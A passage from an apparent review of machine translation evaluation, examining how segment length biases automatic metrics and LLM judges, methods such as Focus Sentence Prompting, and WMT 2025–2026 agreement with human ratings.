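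A per-token penalty should also have a larger effect when the two translations differ more in length, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the minimum length difference rises from 2.5 to 15 per cent, the unweighted average over the ten languages rises by 3 to 4 points in three of the four combinations of metric and direction. In the fourth, COMETKiwi on translations into English, it falls from 64.0 to 56.5 per cent. These averages are noisy because few pairs differ by as much as 15 per cent. For example, the English–Spanish figure for COMETKiwi, 63.6 per cent, is 7 pairs out of 11.

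Natural differences between languages might explain some of this preference for short candidates. The typical ratio of translation length to source length, in tokens, varies by language, so a candidate that is normal in one language could be suspiciously short in another. Zhang and colleagues calculated each language's typical ratio from human translations and found no consistent relationship between it and the preference for short candidates. This check is weak because, with only ten languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. One of their 24 correlations did (0.69, for COMETKiwi into English), which is about as many as chance would produce.

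#### How equal were the pairs?

The experiment used an automatic metric to select pairs of comparable quality, and that metric has some length bias, so an unbiased scorer would not necessarily fall on the 50 per cent line. Suppose the screening metric subtracts 0.1 points per token. Two candidates of 100 and 110 tokens then get the same score only if the longer one is a full point better, and a perfect scorer would choose the longer one every time. In that case, Gemini's apparent preference for long translations might be correct, and the learned metrics would be worse than they look. If the screening metric instead scores long translations too highly, both conclusions reverse. Human ratings of the pairs would remove the problem.

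Even with perfectly matched pairs, counting how often a metric prefers the shorter translation doesn't measure how much harm the bias does. Choosing the shorter of two equally good translations does no harm. The bias is harmful when it makes the metric choose a shorter translation over a better one, and a preference rate of 55 per cent doesn't show how large a quality difference the bias can override. A bias worth a tenth of a point could decide many near-ties but rarely lead to a bad choice. A more informative test would give the longer translation one fewer minor error than the shorter one, then two fewer, and record when the metric starts to choose it reliably.

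The two experiments suggest that bias against long passages is separate from bias against long candidates. Prompted Gemini lowered its scores by up to 8.5 points as passages grew, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer of two candidates. The experiments may have used different Gemini models, so the comparison is loose. But a single scorer could mark down every translation of a long source and still prefer the longer one.

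### The same translations in larger pieces

Domhan and Zhu avoided the problem of finding error-free text by scoring the same translations at three input lengths. They used the WMT24 data for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. The judge received the text one segment at a time, then as whole documents, and then as random groups of five documents joined together. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting source and translation together. Because the translations contained the same errors each time, an ideal judge would report the same total number of errors at each length.

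The final version of the study covers six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judges used a version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt, which asks for a list of errors with their severities, and also had to explain each error. A program then turned the list into a score. As Domhan and Zhu found, the judges listed far fewer errors when given a whole document than when given its segments one by one, and fewer still when given five documents.

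The researchers suspect that answers long enough to list every error in a document are unusual for the models. On the English–German data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged around 300 tokens for a whole document, while its answers for a document's separate segments totalled about 1,000 tokens. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99 per cent of the answers were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of a document's errors would be unusually long.

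Overlooking errors would matter less if the judges still ranked translation systems correctly. Domhan and Zhu measured ranking accuracy as the share of system pairs that a judge put in the same order as the human annotators did. Accuracy fell with longer inputs for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but remained stable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Sonnet also listed fewer errors on longer inputs.

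The study gives exact accuracies, running times and the number of errors listed per second for two of the models. Multiplying the running time by the errors per second gives the approximate number of errors listed, and dividing that by the 13,423 translated documents gives the average per document. The table compares the ordinary prompt with Focus Sentence Prompting, in which the judge assesses one sentence at a time.

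| Judge and method | Errors per document, one at a time | Errors per document, five at a time | Ranking accuracy, one at a time | Ranking accuracy, five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole text at once | 4.7 | 1.7 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence by sentence | 8.9 | 8.6 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole text at once | 5.5 | 2.7 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, sentence by sentence | 11.0 | 10.6 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

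With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 found half as many errors when the input grew from one document to five, and its accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Qwen2.5-32B found almost two thirds fewer errors, but its accuracy did not fall. The number of errors a judge finds is thus only loosely related to how well it ranks.

If one system makes ten errors per document and another makes eight, a judge that catches a quarter of them counts 2.5 and 2.0 and still ranks the systems correctly. But the gap has shrunk from 2 errors to 0.5, so a small random variation can reverse the order. The ranking also becomes less reliable if the judge misses more errors in some systems' output than in others'. Qwen2.5-32B may have had less accuracy to lose, since it started at 72.1 per cent with single documents.

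The five-document inputs are artificial long texts made of unrelated parts, so they test how a judge handles volume, not whether it detects an inconsistent term or a shift in tone across a long document. Their human annotations are the combined annotations of the separate segments. That is the right standard for testing whether a judge finds the same errors in a longer input, which is all that Domhan and Zhu claim to measure. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be better at producing long, complete lists.

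### Ways to make a judge cover the whole text

#### Examples of the right length

The usual GEMBA-MQM prompt contains three examples of annotated translations, each about a sentence long. The short error lists in these examples might lead the judge to produce short lists too. Domhan and Zhu therefore replaced them with five examples about as long as the text to be judged. For a five-document input, each example was also five documents long and had a correspondingly long error list. The number of reported errors barely rose, and ranking accuracy still dropped sharply on long inputs.

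GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked systems better when they had to explain each error, but their accuracy still fell as inputs grew. Having the judge finish with an overall rating from 0 to 100, instead of having a program calculate the score, did not help either. The judge bases that rating on the errors it has just listed, so an incomplete list can distort the rating too.

#### One sentence at a time

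In Focus Sentence Prompting, the judge receives the complete source and translation, along with an instruction to list the errors in only one named sentence of the translation. A three-sentence translation requires three prompts, which differ only in the sentence named at the end. A program then adds up the penalties from the three lists.

The judge can still use the rest of the document, for example when a pronoun in the third sentence refers to a person in the first. The method also doesn't require matching each translated sentence to its source sentence (sentence alignment), which often goes wrong when a translator has merged or split sentences. Instead, the judge has to find the matching part of the source itself.

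This method largely removed the drop in the number of errors listed. DeepSeek-V3 listed 11.0 errors per document with one document in the prompt and 10.6 with five. For Qwen2.5-14B, the smaller Qwen model, ranking accuracy on five documents was 12 points higher than with the ordinary prompt. On single segments, GPT-4o with this method reached 86.5 per cent, about level with the best entries in the WMT24 comparison of metrics, such as the largest COMETKiwi (86.9) and the reference-based MetricX-24 (86.6).

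Differences of less than two points in these accuracies are probably noise. With Focus Sentence Prompting, both models in the table ranked systems 1.6 or 1.7 points more accurately with five documents in the prompt than with one, but the four additional documents are unrelated to the sentence being judged and are unlikely to have helped. DeepSeek's loss of 9.4 points under the ordinary prompt is much too large to be noise.

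The method's success also suggests why the judges missed errors. The prompt is as long as before, since it still contains all five documents, and only the answer is shorter. If the judges missed errors mainly because they read long texts badly, they should have kept missing them. The result fits better with the suspicion that they stop listing errors too early. It isn't conclusive, because naming a sentence also directs the model to a particular place in the text, which may make reading easier too.

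Focus Sentence Prompting uses more prompts and takes more time. On the five-document inputs, it raised the time for the whole test set from 46 to 156 minutes with DeepSeek-V3 and from 13 to 58 minutes with Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the extra time goes into writing out the additional errors. DeepSeek-V3 listed 15.2 errors per second with Focus Sentence Prompting and 13.3 without it, so the time per error hardly changed. All the prompts for a document begin with the same text, which the software can process once and reuse.

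The method has one serious gap. It checks only the sentences of the translation, so it misses any source sentence that the translator left out. If a translation renders four of five source sentences perfectly and drops the fifth, the judge gets four questions and finds no errors. Reranking and reinforcement learning can make this worse, because a system rewarded by such a judge could gain by leaving out whatever is hard to translate. A separate check that every source sentence has a counterpart would catch these omissions, but it would require the alignment that the method was meant to avoid. Repeated sentences are a lesser problem, since the prompt may not make clear which occurrence to judge.

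#### Fine-tuning on several lengths

Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples from WMT23: 35,472 single segments, 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five documents. The fine-tuned model processed each test input in a single pass. The number of errors it reported varied much less across the three lengths, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. All three test languages benefited, although the training data covered only English–German. Because the fine-tuned model compares the whole source with the whole translation, it can also detect a missing sentence, so the researchers prefer it where fine-tuning is possible.

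Prompt examples and fine-tuning both show the model what a complete list for a long text looks like, but only fine-tuning had much effect. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can change the model's tendency to give short answers, but five examples in the prompt may be too few.

### How a judge can report too many errors and too few

Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare the score of a long text with the score of a short one, while Domhan and Zhu compare the errors in a long text with the sum of the errors in its parts.

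Suppose a judge reports two minor errors in each of five segments when it scores them one at a time, and four minor errors when it scores all five together. With 4 points off for each minor error, the scores are as follows.

| What the judge scores | Errors reported | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | 2 | 92 |
| Five segments in one pass | 4 | 84 |
| Five segments separately, penalties added | 10 | 60 |

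From the first row to the second, the score falls by 8 points as the passage grows, which is the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured. From the third row to the second, six errors disappear because the judge scored everything at once, which is the effect that Domhan and Zhu measured. Both occur whenever the number of reported errors grows with length but more slowly than length itself. If a judge reports k errors in one segment and

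k × nᵃ

errors in n segments, the first effect needs an exponent a above 0 and the second needs one below 1. In the example, two errors become four over five segments, so a is about 0.43.

The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B show the same pattern in real data. DeepSeek listed about 5.5 errors when given one document and about 13.4 when given five, far short of the 27 it would have listed for five documents given separately. That is a growth exponent of about 0.56. Qwen went from 4.7 to 8.3, an exponent of about 0.35. A score based on the sum of penalties would fall for both models as the input grew, even though they missed a growing share of what they would have marked in a shorter text.

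Which score in the example is most accurate depends on the translation. If all five segments are perfect, every reported error is a false alarm. The judge's score of 84 for the whole passage is then too low, and the score of 60 from scoring the segments separately and adding the penalties is much worse. If the passage contains ten minor errors, 60 is correct and 84 is far too high. Zhang and colleagues tested perfect translations, while Domhan and Zhu tested translations with errors.

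A remedy for missed errors can therefore increase the penalty on clean text. With Focus Sentence Prompting, false alarms and real errors both grow in proportion to the number of sentences, so a developer who uses it to filter texts of different lengths should divide the total by the number of sentences. Dividing doesn't work with the ordinary prompt, because the count in the example falls from two errors per segment to 0.8 when the judge reads five segments at once, which makes long texts look better than they are.

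The explanation applies only to judges that list errors. For MetricX-24 QE and COMETKiwi, which do not list errors, the drop may have more to do with their training data.

It is also unclear how many of the errors that disappear in long inputs were real. GPT-4o fine-tuned on human annotations marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods, and it ranked systems just as well. Domhan and Zhu note that human annotators mark fewer errors and choose them more carefully. Some of the ten errors in the example might therefore be ones that no human would mark, and losing those does no harm. But on long documents, Focus Sentence Prompting also brought the judges' marks closer to the human ones, in a character-by-character comparison that gave half credit when the severity was wrong. The score falls both when a judge marks correct text and when it misses an error, so the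 marks the method restored must have included a good number of real errors.

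## How well metric scores agree with human ratings as segments get longer

Controlled passages show how a score responds to length, but developers mostly score ordinary translations, where quality and length vary together. Researchers test a metric's accuracy on ordinary translations by comparing its scores with human ratings, which is called meta-evaluation. If a metric is less accurate on long segments, its agreement with the ratings should fall as segments get longer. Agreement has fallen in some tests and risen in others, partly because researchers measured it in different ways.

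### How WMT measures agreement

For rankings of translation systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Ordinary pairwise accuracy, which Domhan and Zhu used, only counts how many pairs of systems a metric orders correctly, so the metric loses just as much for reversing two systems that the raters could hardly tell apart as for reversing a good system and a terrible one. SPA avoids this by taking certainty into account. A significance test on the human scores gives each pair of systems, A and B, a number p between 0 and 1. A value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 favours neither. The same test on the metric's scores gives another p, and the metric's credit for the pair is

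1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

SPA is the average credit over all pairs. If p is 0.02 for the raters and 0.10 for the metric, the credit is 0.92. If the values are 0.45 and 0.55, the raters and the metric rank the two systems in opposite orders, but the evidence for either order is weak, and the credit is still 0.90. A scorer that rates all systems the same has a p of 0.5 for every pair and gets about half the credit when the human ratings clearly separate the two systems, so an SPA near 0.5 is very poor.

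For individual segments, WMT compares translations of the same source in pairs. A metric is right about a pair if it orders the two translations as the raters did, or if both the metric and the raters score them equally. Learned metrics almost never give two different translations the same score, so WMT treats small differences in metric scores as ties, using the cutoff that maximizes the metric's accuracy. For example, if raters give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 84, 82 and 70, the metric is right about two of the three pairs without a cutoff. With a cutoff of 3 points, 84 and 82 count as a tie, and the metric is right about all three pairs.

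The cutoff can only add ties. If an LLM judge gives 80 to two translations that the raters scored 82 and 78, that pair counts as an error at any cutoff.

### Paragraphs built from rated sentences

*Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) reports that metrics trained on sentences perform about as well on longer text as those trained on paragraphs. Human ratings of paragraphs were scarce then, so Daniel Deutsch and three colleagues at Google built some from sentence ratings. WMT's raters had scored consecutive sentences with the rest of the document in view. The researchers joined up to ten of these sentences, all translated by one system and scored by one rater, and treated the result as a paragraph. Its rating was the sum of the sentences' MQM penalties or the average of their DA ratings. In the 2022 data, the median translation was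 27 tokens long for one sentence and 333 for ten.

They then trained three versions of a reference-based metric that differed only in their training data. The first was trained on single sentences, the second on a random sample of passages of one to ten sentences, in which long passages are rare, and the third on equal numbers of passages of each length. All three were trained on DA ratings from 2019 and 2020 and tested on MQM ratings from 2021 and 2022. The version trained on single sentences did about as well as the other two, and COMET-22, a reference-based metric also trained on sentences, didn't fall further behind the three versions as the paragraphs got longer.

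In fact, segment-level agreement rose with length for almost every metric. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that random errors in the ratings and the scores average out over a longer text. This works only if one translation is better fairly consistently. Suppose the true difference between two translations averages δ per sentence and varies around that average with a standard deviation of s, while the metric's error on each difference has a standard deviation of e. If the sentences are independent, the typical size of the true difference over k sentences, relative to the error, is

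√(kδ² + s²) / e

With invented values of δ = 0.5, s = 1 and e = 2, the ratio rises from 0.56 for one sentence to 0.94 for ten. If δ is zero, the ratio stays at 0.5 at any length. Agreement can therefore rise just because some systems are consistently better than others, even if the metric scores each sentence no more accurately in a paragraph than alone.

The exception was PaLM-2, a Google language model that the researchers prompted for a rating from 0 to 100. It gave only a few different ratings, so many translations tied. Human ratings tie less often for longer paragraphs, so PaLM-2's accuracy fell as length increased.

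The researchers also scored each paragraph's sentences separately and averaged the scores. For the metric trained on single sentences, these averages correlated at 0.85 or higher with its scores for whole English–German paragraphs, so the metric seems to score a paragraph roughly as the average of its sentences. This correlation also would not reveal a length penalty that lowered the scores of all ten-sentence paragraphs equally.

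The data limit what the result can show. The systems had translated one sentence at a time, so each translated sentence had an exact counterpart in the reference, with none merged, split or reordered. Deutsch and colleagues expect metrics trained on sentences to do worse on translations made as whole paragraphs, and they call for human ratings of such translations. The paragraph ratings were also built from sentence ratings, which favoured the simple approach of judging each sentence and combining the results.

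Nearly all the metrics in the study also had a reference, which often makes distant context unnecessary. The researchers give an exception in which a Spanish reference omits the pronoun "she", so the metric needs the previous sentence to detect that "he" in a translation is wrong. They suspect such cases are rare and that the missing information is usually nearby. The result is encouraging for reference-based metrics, but developers can learn little from it about QE metrics such as COMETKiwi.

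### The 2025 results

WMT's 2025 evaluation came closer to the data that Deutsch and colleagues had called for. Its segments were paragraph-like, and its 16 language pairs included English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scorers with human ratings. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare word vectors from the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the short character sequences the two texts share. None of the three is trained on human ratings. TASER is a prompted system built on o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. The last two rows are test scorers like those Perrella and colleagues built, which lack information by design.

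| Scorer | Uses a reference | SPA, all systems | SPA, systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics | Segment-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
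| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Translation only | No | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Source only | No | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

LLM judges ranked systems best, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore did best on individual segments. COMETKiwi's SPA was 0.526, barely above that of a scorer that never receives the translation. A scorer that receives only the translation, and so cannot check it against the source, did better than COMETKiwi on both measures.

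Lavie and colleagues checked whether SPA itself caused the older metrics' unexpected strength at ranking systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results (0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22), so SPA doesn't explain it, and they leave the cause open.

### Why the older metrics did so well on segments

#### Ties and references

Much of the LLM judges' weakness on segments probably comes from giving many translations the same score. The source-only scorer calls every pair a tie, so it is right only when the human raters also tied the pair. Its accuracy was 0.193, so about 19 per cent of the pairs were human ties. Picking a winner at random for every pair would get half of the remaining 81 per cent right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4, Command A, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B all scored below that, between 0.352 and 0.382. They are unlikely to order translations worse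 than chance, since they ranked whole systems well, with an SPA of 0.79 or more.

Longer segments could have lowered agreement with human ratings even if the judges' comprehension did not decline. If human ties become rarer in longer segments, as Deutsch and colleagues found, a judge that uses only a few round numbers will tie more pairs that humans ranked differently. A different way of prompting may help, since GEMBA-v2, a judge built on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.533. Ties may not fully explain Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.176, which is lower than it would have got by calling every pair a tie. The calibration should have prevented that, so some of its output may have been missing or unusable.

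References account for another part of the gap. All three leading metrics had a reference translation, but most LLM judges did not. With a reference, TASER's segment-level accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.549, almost level with chrF.

#### Systems tuned to score well

Neither ties nor references explain why chrF did better than COMET-22, which also uses a reference and gives finely graded scores. Some teams had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which may explain the difference, because a metric tends to overrate output optimised for it. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level comparison using mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF barely changed. The gap shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning accounts for about four fifths of the original gap.

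The organisers did not repeat the segment-level comparison. The same bias should affect it too, because each pair compares two systems' translations of the same source, and an overrated system would win pairs it should lose. COMET-22 trailed chrF by only 0.015 on segments, so even a modest bias could explain the gap without any effect of length.

Even without the tuned systems, COMETKiwi's SPA was still only 0.551, while MetricX-25 without a reference reached 0.747. We would expect this gap if long segments were the problem, because COMETKiwi has a short window and was trained on sentences. But MetricX-25 is also much larger and newer, and most of its training ratings are of sentences too. Comparing the two only on segments that fit into COMETKiwi's window would at least show how much truncation matters.

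#### The choice of texts

To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. This could favour chrF. It compares characters, so it would give similar scores to two translations that differ only by a missing "not", although one is badly wrong. The selection may have removed many such cases, which are among those chrF handles worst. On the other hand, larger differences probably make the comparison easier for every metric. The organisers don't test whether the selection favours chrF, but they could check whether its lead over COMET-22 grows with the diversity of the translations within the half that people rated.

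They also chose difficult source texts, using a model that predicts difficulty from the source alone. Difficulty can't directly explain the segment-level result, because both translations in a pair have the same source. It could matter indirectly if the texts contained slang or literary language that is rare in learned metrics' training data. Lavie and colleagues note that these metrics do worse on unfamiliar domains.

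#### New languages and broken translations

A learned metric may have little or no training data for a new language, but chrF needs only a reference translation. Some systems also made an unusual kind of error for these languages, translating into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic or writing Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic.

Catastrophic translations, which Lavie and colleagues defined as those with an ESA score below 10, were extremely common in Arabic. They measured how well each scorer identified these translations with F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic. Many scorers had an F1 of 76 per cent for Egyptian Arabic, the same as the source-only scorer. Flagging every translation would also give 76 per cent if about 61 per cent of the translations were catastrophic.

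In Serbian, chrF was poor at detecting text in the wrong script, even though such text shares few characters with the reference. Its F1 was 17 per cent, against 42 for COMET-22, 73 for Claude 4 and 86 for a second human rater, so its strong overall result doesn't seem to come from catching these failures. The quality of the references mattered more. On average, chrF's SPA was 0.152 lower in languages with poor references than in languages with good ones. The drop was 0.163 for YiSi-1 and only 0.043 for COMET-22.

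#### Noise in the ratings

Human ratings of a single segment are noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement between annotators under both MQM and ESA. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten annotators each scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. If that noise were independent for each score, a perfect metric comparing two translations whose true quality differs by 5 points would agree with a single annotator only about 59 per cent of the time. The real figure should be higher, because a strict annotator marks down both translations, which doesn't change which one scores higher.

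This kind of noise makes all scorers' results more similar, and it may partly explain why the best segment-level accuracy was only 0.558. It doesn't explain why chrF beat COMET-22, unless the raters' mistakes happened to favour translations that resemble the reference.

#### Length itself

Length could plausibly favour the older metrics, because a system translating a whole paragraph can move information from one sentence to another. This barely affects chrF, which counts the same character sequences wherever they occur. BERTScore can likewise match a word to its counterpart elsewhere in the paragraph. A learned metric trained only on single sentences may treat the moved information as an omission in one place and an addition in another. Deutsch and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure.

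The published averages combine segments of all lengths, so they can't show whether long text is the problem. The most direct test would group each language pair's segments by length and compare COMET-22 with chrF in every group, excluding the metric-tuned systems. If long text is the problem, COMET-22 should agree with human ratings better than chrF on short segments and worse on long ones. Using longer segments leaves fewer per language pair, so the groups might be too small to give a clear result for any single pair.

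### The 2026 results

WMT kept the long segments in 2026, and this time the best LLM judges also led on individual segments. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the official results, averaged over eight translation directions. The segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), is new. Higher is better on both measures.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
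|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Gemini and GPT beat chrF by a wide margin at the segment level, without using references. The Tencent team writes that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics, but chrF beat gemba-poly on both measures. The rest of the 2025 pattern partly holds. chrF fell slightly behind COMET-22 on segments but still ranked systems better, and it beat xCOMET-XXL and COMETKiwi on both measures. BERTScore dropped well behind. The team reprinted only some of the results, to compare them with its own evaluator, and included none for any version of MetricX.

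The change of measure makes it hard to say how much the judges improved. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed PDP, which measures how well the differences between a metric's scores for translations of the same source correlate with the differences between the human scores. Suppose the raters give three translations 82, 80 and 40, and a judge gives them 80, 80 and 40. Under the 2025 measure, the judge is wrong about one pair in three. Under PDP, the human differences are 2, 42 and 40 and the judge's are 0, 40 and 40, so the correlation is above 0.99. Using round numbers therefore hardly lowers a judge's result under PDP, though it probably lowered the judges' results a lot in 2025.

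PDP also weights large differences heavily. Pearson correlation is very sensitive to outliers, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) notes in the context of ranking systems. A few broken translations could therefore dominate the result, and a judge that reliably catches them could get a high PDP even if it often misorders good translations. A developer who wants a judge for reranking also needs to know how it does on small differences.

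The two years also differ in other ways. According to WMT's (2026) task description, raters used contrastive ESA, with three translations on screen at once. References in 2026 came from people correcting machine output or from automatic selection, whereas in 2025 professionals had translated from scratch. The eight directions in the table, which WMT had asked entrants to prioritise, include new ones such as Czech–Vietnamese and English–Northern Sámi. Garland and Berger (2026), who entered the competition with an LLM judge, wrote in *Pterodactyl* that the effect of the new rating method was not yet known.

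The human ratings and all the metric scores from 2025 are public, so evaluating the scores with PDP is possible and would remove one of these uncertainties. If GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 also ranked above chrF under PDP, the old measure would explain most of the reversal. If they still ranked below it, better judges or the new conditions would be the more likely reason.

The 2026 results show that the best current judges' scores can agree well with human ratings on long segments, but not whether agreement would be even better on short ones.

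### When scores fall with length and nobody has rated the text

Most developers have no human ratings of their own texts, but they can still check whether scores fall with length. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) did this for EU20, a collection of five English test sets for language models, translated into 20 European languages by the translation service DeepL. They scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL, without references, and calculated the Spearman correlation between score and length in words for each language and test set. This correlation compares rank orders and is −1 if every longer text scores lower than every shorter one.

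| Test set | Median length in words | Median score (0 to 1) | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | about −0.25 to −0.43 |
| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | about −0.39 to −0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | about −0.29 to −0.47 |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | about −0.39 to −0.68 |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | often below −0.60 |

Each range covers the different languages, and MMLU and GSM8K share a single range. In almost every case, longer translations tended to score lower. The strongest correlation reported is −0.75, for HellaSwag in German.

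These correlations fit a biased metric, but they would look the same if longer texts were harder to translate and the metric scored them fairly. For a given increase in length,

change in score = change in true quality + change in bias

If the average score falls from 90 to 80 as segments grow from 50 to 150 words, the scores alone can't show how much of the drop comes from lower quality and how much from a change in the metric's bias. Either one could account for all 10 points, as could any combination that adds up to 10.

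The strength of the correlation between segment length and metric score doesn't show how large the length penalty is. If a metric subtracted a thousandth of a point per word and nothing else affected its scores, the correlation would be −1, even though the penalty would be too small to matter. A large penalty could produce a much weaker correlation if quality varied a lot for other reasons.

Some of the low scores seem to reflect worse translations. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best continuation of an unfinished text, and the answer options are often fragments. DeepL appears to have had trouble with this format, because 327 of the 10,042 English items had at least one translation with empty answer options. Thellmann and colleagues also had a language model mark errors, and it found a higher share of accuracy errors in the test sets with lower scores, especially HellaSwag. This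 is some evidence that the translations differ in quality, though a model's error marks can't replace human ratings.

Across test sets, text length doesn't predict the strength of the correlations very well. TruthfulQA's texts are longer than MMLU's, but its correlations are weaker. MMLU covers many school and professional subjects, so its longer questions may also differ from the shorter ones in content. Comparing items within one subject would remove some of that difference. Separating bias from quality would still require human ratings for short and long items, to check whether the scores fall faster than the ratings as items get longer.

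## Whether the human ratings themselves capture the quality of a whole document

Human ratings can reveal a metric's errors on documents only if the ratings reflect how good the documents are. WMT's raters see the whole document but score one segment at a time, and the document's score is the average of those segment scores. Suppose one translation of a contract gets 85 for each of its ten paragraphs. Another gets 92 for nine paragraphs and 22 for the tenth, which reverses the meaning of a payment clause. Both average 85, though few clients would call them equally good. The average also doesn't reflect how well the paragraphs fit together, unless raters lower a particular paragraph's score when they fit poorly.

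### Why raters score documents in pieces

Human raters can reach a different verdict when they judge whole documents instead of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations. On faithfulness to the source, the translators had no significant preference when they judged single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human version when they judged whole documents. One machine-translated article rendered the same name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", an inconsistency that is hard to notice one sentence at a time.

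WMT tried document scores in 2019. According to Kim (2025), in *Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, these scores had little statistical power and often left systems tied, so WMT went back to scoring smaller units with the surrounding text displayed. A document of ten segments yields ten segment scores but only one document score, so document scoring produces much less data for the same amount of reading. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, calls full-document annotation cumbersome and also splits documents into chunks for its raters, although the systems had translated whole documents.

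Some evidence suggests that averaging segment scores is good enough. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that average segment scores approximate annotators' document ratings reasonably well. But the same annotators gave both, so their document ratings may partly reflect their segment scores. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) also collected both kinds of grade, for 20 news documents of eight segments each. The lowest segment grade predicted the document grade about as well as the average did. Unlike the average, a score based on the worst segment would separate the two contracts.

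### Documents mixed from several systems

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether ESA scores respond to the coherence of a document. They used news, social media and literary texts from WMT's 2025 English–Korean data, each translated by nine systems and a human. Ten professional translators scored the segments alone, in a coherent document from a single system, and in a mixed document, which keeps the source segments in the same order but takes each translation from a randomly chosen system. Two annotators scored each of the 3,070 translations in each setting, for a total of 18,420 ratings.

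Mixing systems is easy to notice in Korean, because the verb at the end of each sentence shows how formal the speaker is being. In one mixed passage, three consecutive sentences go from plain to formal polite to informal polite, though nothing in the English justifies the changes. Terms and names also varied from segment to segment. If ESA scores reflect coherence, the mixed documents should have received lower scores and more error marks.

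| Setting | Average score | Errors marked per segment | Major errors per segment | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated segments | 85.56 | 2.36 | 0.63 | 76 |
| Coherent documents | 86.11 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 61 |
| Mixed documents | 86.93 | 2.37 | 0.53 | 56 |

The mixed documents actually scored slightly higher than the coherent ones.

Kim and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether segments receive similar scores in coherent and mixed documents. An ordinary significance test could not show this, because a study with too few ratings would also find no significant difference. They decided in advance that a gap of less than 3 points out of 100 would be too small to matter, so the whole range of plausible values for the gap had to lie between −3 and +3. In 308 cases, the same annotator had scored a source segment in both kinds of document. The coherent version averaged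 1.00 point lower, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.05 to +0.04, so the scores passed.

The three-point margin is fairly generous, since several of the systems are less than two points apart, but the choice of margin hardly affects the result. The interval ends at +0.04, so the data are barely compatible with even a small bonus for coherence. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval indicates, because the 308 cases come from only 23 source documents and ten annotators.

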